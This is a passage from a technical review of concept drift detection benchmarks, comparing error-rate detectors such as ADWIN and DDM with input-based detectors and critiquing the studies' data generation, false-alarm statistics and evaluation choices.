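Poenaru-Olaru, Cruz and colleagues (2022), in *Are Concept Drift Detectors Reliable Alarming Systems?*, present their work as the first comparison of error-rate detectors with input-based ones. They tested five error-rate detectors (DDM, EDDM, ADWIN, HDDM-A and HDDM-W), each with five classifiers: naive Bayes, a Hoeffding tree and three boosting methods. They also tested 16 variants of three input-based methods. They ran the first, EDE, with two statistical tests, Kolmogorov-Smirnov and Mann-Whitney. The other two methods count examples in the cells of a kdq-tree, one built on the original features and the other on their principal components, and they ran each with seven distance measures.

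Three of the five datasets were artificial. One was SEA, which has three numerical features. The other two came from the Agrawal generator, which produces imaginary loan applications with six numerical and three categorical features. Each stream had one drift, where the generator switched to a new labelling rule. The researchers repeated every experiment with ten random seeds.

The researchers trained the classifiers on the first part of each stream and then did not update them, as with many deployed models. They divided the rest of the stream into equal batches and recorded which ones triggered an alarm. The false alarm rate is the share of drift-free batches that triggered an alarm. Delay ranges from 0 to 1, and the published values suggest that each batch of delay adds 0.2. The table gives the results for abrupt drift.

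| | SEA | Agrawal 1 | Agrawal 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADWIN on errors: delay | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ADWIN on errors: false alarm rate | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Input-based variants that caught all ten drifts | 14 of 16 | 3 of 16 | 7 of 16 |
| Delay of those variants | 0 | 0.04–0.20 | 0.04–0.16 |
| False alarm rate of those variants | 10–40% | 32–41% | 15–30% |

ADWIN achieved these results with every classifier, but the other error-rate detectors were less reliable. DDM and EDDM missed every abrupt drift, and HDDM-A caught at most three in ten on any dataset. HDDM-W caught all the drifts in the Agrawal streams, usually without false alarms, but with naive Bayes it flagged every drift-free batch in the second stream. A study whose only error-rate detectors were DDM and EDDM would have found input-based monitoring clearly better.

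Poenaru-Olaru and colleagues blame one-hot encoding for the poor results of the input-based variants on the Agrawal data. This encoding replaces each categorical feature with a yes-or-no column for every category, so most of the values are zeros. When the features were not rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, the input-based detectors found no drift, while the error-rate detectors were unaffected. Adding noise to 10% or 20% of the data made little difference to either family, but the noise was the same before and after the drift.

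### How much data lies behind the false alarm rates

Only the first two test batches in the artificial streams were free of drift, so with ten seeds, each false alarm rate is based on about 20 batches. ADWIN's rate of 0% is therefore compatible with a true rate of up to about 14% per batch. The best input-based variants on SEA had a rate of 10%, or two batches in 20. That difference from ADWIN could easily be due to chance, but a rate of 40% is clearly worse.

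The delays are also measured coarsely. *Analysis of Mixed Concept Drift Detectors in Deployed Machine Learning Models* (Zamfirescu, 2023), a bachelor's thesis supervised by members of the same group, used the same kind of setup. Its stream had 30,000 training examples followed by seven test batches of 10,000, with the drift at example 55,000, in the middle of the third batch. An alarm 5,000 examples after the drift therefore still counts as immediate.

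With this layout, DDM's complete failure is hard to explain from its formula. If the fixed model has an error rate of 10% for 25,000 test examples before the drift, a lasting rise to 11% should trigger DDM before the end of the stream. ADWIN caught every drift in the first possible batch, and it would need a rise of about 3 percentage points to raise an alarm within 5,000 examples. The changes were therefore probably large enough for DDM to detect, and its failure may be due more to how the study ran it than to the method itself.

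### How the inputs came to change

The results on artificial data are more puzzling. 14 of the 16 input-based variants detected the drift in all ten SEA streams, each time in the first possible batch. But SEA and Agrawal create drift by switching the labelling rule, which should leave the inputs unchanged, as in change A, so tests on the inputs should detect nothing.

Class balancing is the likely explanation. Poenaru-Olaru and colleagues generated these streams with MOA, a software framework for data streams, and made the two classes equally common. MOA's documentation page *Streams* lists a class-balancing option for both generators. To keep the classes equal, a generator must leave out some examples of the more common class. The labelling rule determines which examples belong to that class, so a new rule also changes which inputs remain.

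Suppose a SEA stream labels an example positive if its first two features add up to at most 8. Both features are uniform between 0 and 10, so 32% of examples are positive without class balancing and 50% with it. If the threshold then rises to 9, the share of positives rises to 40.5% without balancing and stays at 50% with it. The share of all examples with a sum of 8 or less stays at 32% without balancing, but falls from 50% to about 40% with it, which an input-based test with thousands of examples can easily detect.

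The experiments with unbalanced classes fit this explanation. When one class was twice as common as the other, most input-based variants missed between 20% and 90% of the drifts. A ratio of 1 to 2 is close to what SEA produces by itself with a threshold of 8, so the inputs may hardly have changed in those streams. The drifts that the variants still caught are weak evidence that they can detect drift, because a detector that flags 40% of drift-free batches has a 92% chance of raising at least one false alarm in five such batches.

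Poenaru-Olaru and colleagues were unsure how class imbalance affects drift detection, because detectors could still find the drift in the electricity data, where the class ratio in the relevant week was about 1 to 6. But the inputs themselves changed in that data, so the detectors didn't need balanced classes to find the drift.

Two other papers support the view that a new labelling rule normally doesn't show in the inputs. In *A benchmark and survey of fully unsupervised concept drift detectors*, Lukats, Zielinski and colleagues (2024) found few existing generators suitable for their tests, because many change only the labels. In *Evaluating Data Drift Detection and Its Effects on Machine Learning System Performance*, Helfstein Rocha and Braghetto (2026) ran three input-based methods on a SEA stream whose labelling rule changed while its input distribution stayed stable. The methods raised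 alarms, but not specifically where the rule changed. When the researchers changed the features instead, the alarms tended to fall near the changes.

The 2022 comparison on artificial data therefore tested input-based detectors on a side effect of balancing, rather than on pure real drift, which they can't detect, or on an ordinary shift in the inputs. This suggests another reason, besides one-hot encoding, for the poor results on the Agrawal data. Balancing mainly shifts the features that the labelling rule uses, and a method that monitors all the features together may miss that shift.

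Zamfirescu's results also make one-hot encoding look less decisive. Zamfirescu tested UDetect, which monitors how far examples lie from their centre, and SQSI, which compares a classifier's scores on old and new data. On the first Agrawal dataset, SQSI flagged more than half of the drift-free batches with one-hot encoding, but about a fifth or fewer when categories were converted to ordinary numbers. On the second Agrawal dataset, it flagged fewer than 10% either way. Once the features were on a common scale, UDetect had no false alarms and no detection delay on the first dataset, with or without one-hot encoding. However, Zamfirescu had changed UDetect's settings because it found no drift in any of the artificial streams with the original ones.

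### Alarms before a gradual drift

The strongest evidence against error-rate detectors came from tests on gradual drift. ADWIN and HDDM-W had few problems when the drift took up to 1,000 examples. When it took 10,000 or 20,000, their false alarm rates rose as high as 100%, while those of the input-based detectors stayed roughly the same. Poenaru-Olaru and colleagues therefore doubt that error-rate detectors are practical, because an operator can't know how fast the next drift will be.

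But a detector can't react to examples it hasn't received yet, so if the streams were the same before the drift, the drift's width can't have affected the number of alarms before it. Either the wider drifts had already begun in the batches counted as drift-free, or the streams differed in some other way.

MOA probably started the drift before the position the user set. Gomes and Bifet (2017) explain in *Tutorial 5* that this position is the centre of the drift, and that the share of examples from the new concept rises along an S-shaped curve. If the centre is at example 55,000 and the width is 20,000, about 13% of the second test batch already follows the new concept, so an alarm there would be an early detection. However, only about 2% of the first batch would follow the new concept, so a false alarm rate of 100% would still need another explanation. So would the smaller rise in false alarms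 that seems to have begun at a width of 5,000, where almost none of the second batch would follow the new concept. The result is too uncertain to show that slow drift makes error-rate detectors unreliable.

### Electricity prices and delayed flights

The two real datasets do not have the balancing problem, and earlier research had identified a drift in each. In the electricity data, three features that had been constant began to vary when a wider market opened on 2 May 1997. The reference sample ran from May 1996 to mid-April 1997, and each test batch covered a week. The airline task is to predict whether a flight will be late. The reference sample was a Monday and a Tuesday, each later day was one batch, and the drift was the weekend, starting on Friday.

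| | Electricity | Airlines |
|---|---|---|
| ADWIN | Right week, no false alarms | Right day; false alarm rate 50% with naive Bayes, 100% with other classifiers |
| DDM | Right week; no false alarms with three classifiers, 100% with two | Missed the drift with two classifiers; 100% false alarms with three |
| HDDM-A and HDDM-W | Right week, 100% false alarms | Right day, 100% false alarms |
| Most input-based variants | Right week, 100% false alarms | Right day, 100% false alarms |
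| Kulsinski distance, principal components | Right week, no false alarms | No alarms |
| Kulsinski distance, original features | No alarms | No alarms |

Each false alarm rate here comes from only two batches (two weeks in April for the electricity data, Wednesday and Thursday for the flight data). A detector that flagged weeks by coin toss would get a perfect result on the electricity data one time in eight. ADWIN's perfect result on that data is somewhat more convincing because it occurred with all five classifiers. The input-based method had a perfect result in one of its 16 variants, which is about what chance could produce.

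Many of the other alarms may have been correct in the narrower sense that p(x) had changed. One week in April naturally differs from a sample covering most of a year, and Wednesday flights may differ from Monday and Tuesday flights. An input-based detector is right to report such differences, but the evaluators counted only the change they had in mind.

### Fourteen detectors on real data with artificial drift

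Cerqueira and colleagues also compared both families, with much more data. They ran 14 detectors on seven real datasets with the four kinds of injected drift described in the previous section. Twelve of the detectors watched the errors of a Hoeffding tree, STUDD watched how well a student model imitated the tree, and one version of ABCD watched the inputs. The table gives the average F1 scores of six of the detectors on abrupt drift.

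| Detector and signal | Features rearranged | High values of one feature removed | One class made rarer | Labels of one class swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEED, errors | 0.61 | 0.24 | 0.30 | 0.37 |
| STEPD, errors | 0.53 | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.33 |
| ADWIN, errors | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| STUDD, imitation errors | 0.27 | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| ABCD, errors | 0.51 | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| ABCD, inputs | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

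The two versions of ABCD allow an unusually clean comparison of the families because they apply the same test to different signals. When the features swapped places, ABCD on inputs was nearly perfect and ranked first on every dataset. When the labels of one class changed, ABCD on inputs detected nothing and had an average rank of 13.1 out of 14, while ABCD on errors had an average rank of 3.6. These results show the pattern of changes A and B in real data.

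The second column is surprising because ABCD on inputs had an average rank of 12.7, even though removing the upper half of a feature's values is essentially change B.

ABCD failed when high values were removed because it monitors reconstruction error. Rearranging the features destroys the relations that the compressor has learned, so the reconstructions get much worse. Removing high values leaves those relations intact, and the remaining examples look like ones the compressor has already seen. A Kolmogorov-Smirnov test on the affected feature would detect the removal, since the distance for a continuous feature would be about 0.5, as in change B. The same reasoning may explain why ABCD missed the change in class frequencies, which also alters the inputs when the classes look different.

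The benchmark did not include a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test or any other direct comparison of input distributions. Its results for "inputs" therefore cover only one detector and would be a poor basis for rejecting data-based monitoring.

STUDD paired with ADWIN did as well as ADWIN monitoring the model's errors when the features swapped places, but worse on the other three drifts. It detected 41% of the label swaps. A student's imitation of a fixed teacher can't reveal such a change, but here the teacher kept learning from labels, so its predictions could change after the swap and stop matching the student's. However, an F1 of 0.11 with that recall implies a precision of roughly 6%, about what random alarms would achieve, so many of these detections were probably luck.

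### Low scores even for the best detectors

Cerqueira and colleagues recommend SEED and STEPD when the kind of drift is unknown, because both were among the top three in most tests. ABCD, when applied to the model's errors, performed almost as well and raised fewer false alarms, but it took longer to run. Much of STEPD's success came from tuning on the other datasets, whereas SEED did no better with tuned settings than with its defaults.

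Even the recommended detectors missed many drifts. SEED caught 93% of the abrupt rearrangements but only 58% of the label swaps and 29% of the cases where high values disappeared. Some of those misses are harmless, because removing part of the inputs may not make a model less accurate.

A detector can also rank first when none of the detectors does well. When high values of a feature gradually disappeared, GMA had the best average rank, though its alarms were no more precise than random ones.

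The authors conclude that gradual drift is harder to detect than abrupt drift, and their main results on real data support this. SEED's precision on label swaps was 23% with gradual drift, and its F1 score was lower than with abrupt drift on most kinds of change. On artificial streams, however, most error-rate detectors scored higher with gradual drift. ADWIN's F1 score on SEA was 0.04 with abrupt drift and 0.54 with gradual drift. This is probably because the detection window for a gradual drift includes the whole transition, so more alarms count as correct.

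The score of 0.04 also conflicts with ADWIN's perfect result on SEA in the 2022 study. Poenaru-Olaru and colleagues kept the model fixed, so its error stayed high after the drift and ADWIN had tens of thousands of examples in which to detect it. In the newer benchmark, the tree keeps learning, and its error can fall again before ADWIN has enough evidence. The older study also recorded at most one result per batch, while the newer one counts each false alarm separately. ADWIN may therefore suit an operator with a fixed model much better than one whose model learns continuously.

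### Input-based detectors compared with one another

Lukats and colleagues looked only at detectors that never need labels. They found 61 publications, but most were unsuitable for their benchmark, including 21 whose methods needed labels after all and 15 that didn't describe the method precisely enough to program it reliably. They tested seven of the remaining ten methods on 11 real streams. The other three were too slow or depended too much on chance. Poenaru-Olaru and colleagues had met the same obstacle and had to write their own versions of all three input-based methods. This difficulty is one practical reason so many benchmarks include only error-rate detectors.

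Only one of the 11 streams had drift times the researchers could use. It records the wingbeats of insects flying through a sensor, 52,848 in all, with five abrupt changes in temperature that alter how the insects fly. The table shows each detector's best configuration by mean time ratio.

| Detector | Drifts missed | Mean delay | Examples between false alarms | Mean time ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
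| D3 | 60% | 92 | 20,664 | 105 |
| BNDM | 0% | 146 | 4,927 | 34 |
| SPLL | 20% | 133 | 5,185 | 31 |
| CSDDM | 0% | 220 | 2,328 | 11 |
| OCDD | 20% | 340 | 3,348 | 8 |
| IBDD | 40% | 211 | 2,451 | 7 |
| UDetect | 20% | 248 | 1,446 | 5 |

D3, which trains a classifier to separate old examples from new ones, ranked first by a wide margin even though it missed three of the five drifts. BNDM, which applies a Bayesian two-sample test to each feature, caught all five within about 150 examples on average, but it also raised a false alarm roughly every 5,000 examples, or about ten over the whole stream. An operator who can retrain at little expense would probably prefer BNDM. Each detector's figures come from the best of many configurations tried on the same stream used for the ranking, so they are all optimistic.

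These results still show that input-based detectors can find natural changes quickly. Five drifts in one stream are too few for a firm ranking, and UDetect came last here despite having no false alarms in Zamfirescu's experiments.

On the other ten streams, Lukats and colleagues had to rely on the accuracy of a classifier that restarted at every alarm. This measure hardly distinguished the detectors. On the insect stream with known drifts, the best accuracy for each detector was between 65.4% and 66.6%, although the detectors' mean time ratios differed by a factor of more than 20. IBDD had the highest accuracy on five of the 11 streams, but it could also raise alarms more often than any other detector.

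The researchers also divided the gain in accuracy by the number of alarms. This ratio favoured detectors that rarely raise alarms, and on seven streams it tended to rank configurations in the opposite order to accuracy. They recommend D3, IBDD or SPLL, depending on which measure matters to the user.

### Rankings of error-rate detectors

Iovine and colleagues also used several versions of the insect data, but they tested only error-rate detectors and used a different score. Their results therefore can't be combined with those of Lukats and colleagues to see which family did better on that data.

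One benchmark compared ten detectors on 16 datasets. ADWIN detected the largest share of drifts. ADWIN, CUSUM, HDDM and SEED reacted fastest and had strong overall scores, but ADWIN and SEED also raised more false alarms than most. DDM and Page-Hinkley raised few false alarms but reacted slowly. SEED's score varied least with the settings of the shared base learner, while DDM's was among the more variable. No detector was best on every measure, and gradual drift was again harder to detect than abrupt drift.

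Aguiar and Cano tested nine error-rate detectors with a Hoeffding tree on 2,760 artificial streams. Some of their results contradict those of the other two benchmarks.

| Detector | Cerqueira and colleagues | Iovine and colleagues | Aguiar and Cano |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADWIN | Strong on some drifts, weak on others | Caught the most drifts | Highest F1, but only 12% |
| Page-Hinkley | Near the bottom | Few false alarms, slow | Second-highest F1, 10% |
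| STEPD | Among the best | Not tested | About 4,600 false alarms per stable stream |
| EWMA chart | Caught at most 10% of abrupt drifts | Too few detections for some comparisons | About 900 false alarms per stable stream |
| DDM | Middling to poor | Few false alarms, slow | Missed about 95% of drifts |

Different settings probably explain much of this. An EWMA chart can raise hundreds of alarms with one limit and hardly any with another. Page-Hinkley has no built-in scale either, so a threshold that suits one generator's error rate may work very badly for another's.

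DDM may also have missed drifts because its input was coded in reverse. Aguiar and Cano's formula gives the detector a 1 for a correct prediction and a 0 for an error, the opposite of the usual coding. DDM detects only rises in the signal, so with this coding it would react when the model improved and miss a fall in accuracy. ADWIN detects changes in either direction, so the coding does not affect it. If the program used this coding, the results are little evidence of how well DDM works. The formula may instead be a misprint, in which case DDM's misses need another explanation, such as a tree that recovers too quickly.

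It is harder to dismiss the findings that ADWIN ranked near the top in two of the three benchmarks and that false alarms are generally common. Even in Aguiar and Cano's study, where ADWIN came first, only about 7% of its alarms were correct.

### Drift in part of the input space

Aguiar and Cano mainly asked whether detectors can find a drift that affects only some of the data. They call a drift local if it changes part of a class, for example by moving one cluster of its examples, and global if it changes the whole class. Either kind can affect one class or several. The table shows the share of drifts that four of the detectors caught.

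| Detector | Part of one class | All of one class | Part of several classes | All of several classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADWIN | 22% | 39% | 30% | 43% |
| Page-Hinkley | 64% | 76% | 71% | 76% |
| HDDM | 67% | 69% | 81% | 79% |
| DDM | 5% | 6% | 5% | 6% |

ADWIN was nearly twice as likely to detect a drift that affected a whole class as one that affected only part of a class, and its mean delay was shorter, at about 1,900 examples compared with 2,700. This is expected of a detector that monitors only the overall error rate.

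The pattern was weaker for the other detectors. HDDM did slightly better on local drifts than on global ones when several classes changed. But it raised 42 false alarms per stable stream, compared with 4 for ADWIN and 12 for Page-Hinkley, so some of its detections were probably due to chance. The higher recall of HDDM and Page-Hinkley therefore doesn't show that they are better at finding local drift.

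An input-based detector might do better on some of these streams. When a cluster of examples moves, p(x) changes, and a method that monitors small regions could detect the change before the errors add up. Other streams in the benchmark change the labels at the leaves of a random tree, which may leave nothing for an input-based detector to find. Aguiar and Cano didn't test any input-based detectors, so this comparison still needs to be done.

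### Immediate labels and recorded data

All these benchmarks give error-rate detectors the true label straight after each prediction, which removes the main practical reason for watching the inputs, that labels can arrive late. In the benchmark by Cerqueira and colleagues, an alarm for an abrupt drift counts as correct only if it comes within 500 to 2,500 examples, depending on the dataset. If labels arrived more than 2,500 examples late, error-rate detectors could catch an abrupt drift in time only by luck. ABCD on inputs would still score 0.98 for rearranged features and zero for swapped labels, so no detector would work for swapped labels.

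The benchmarks also replay recorded or generated data, so an alarm has no consequences and nobody has to decide how to respond. The pathology study in the section on missing labels is closer to the situation of a hospital that installs a model. If a benchmark counted every change in the inputs as drift, an input-based detector's alarms at both of the study's new sites would count as correct, although the tumour classifier got much worse at only one.
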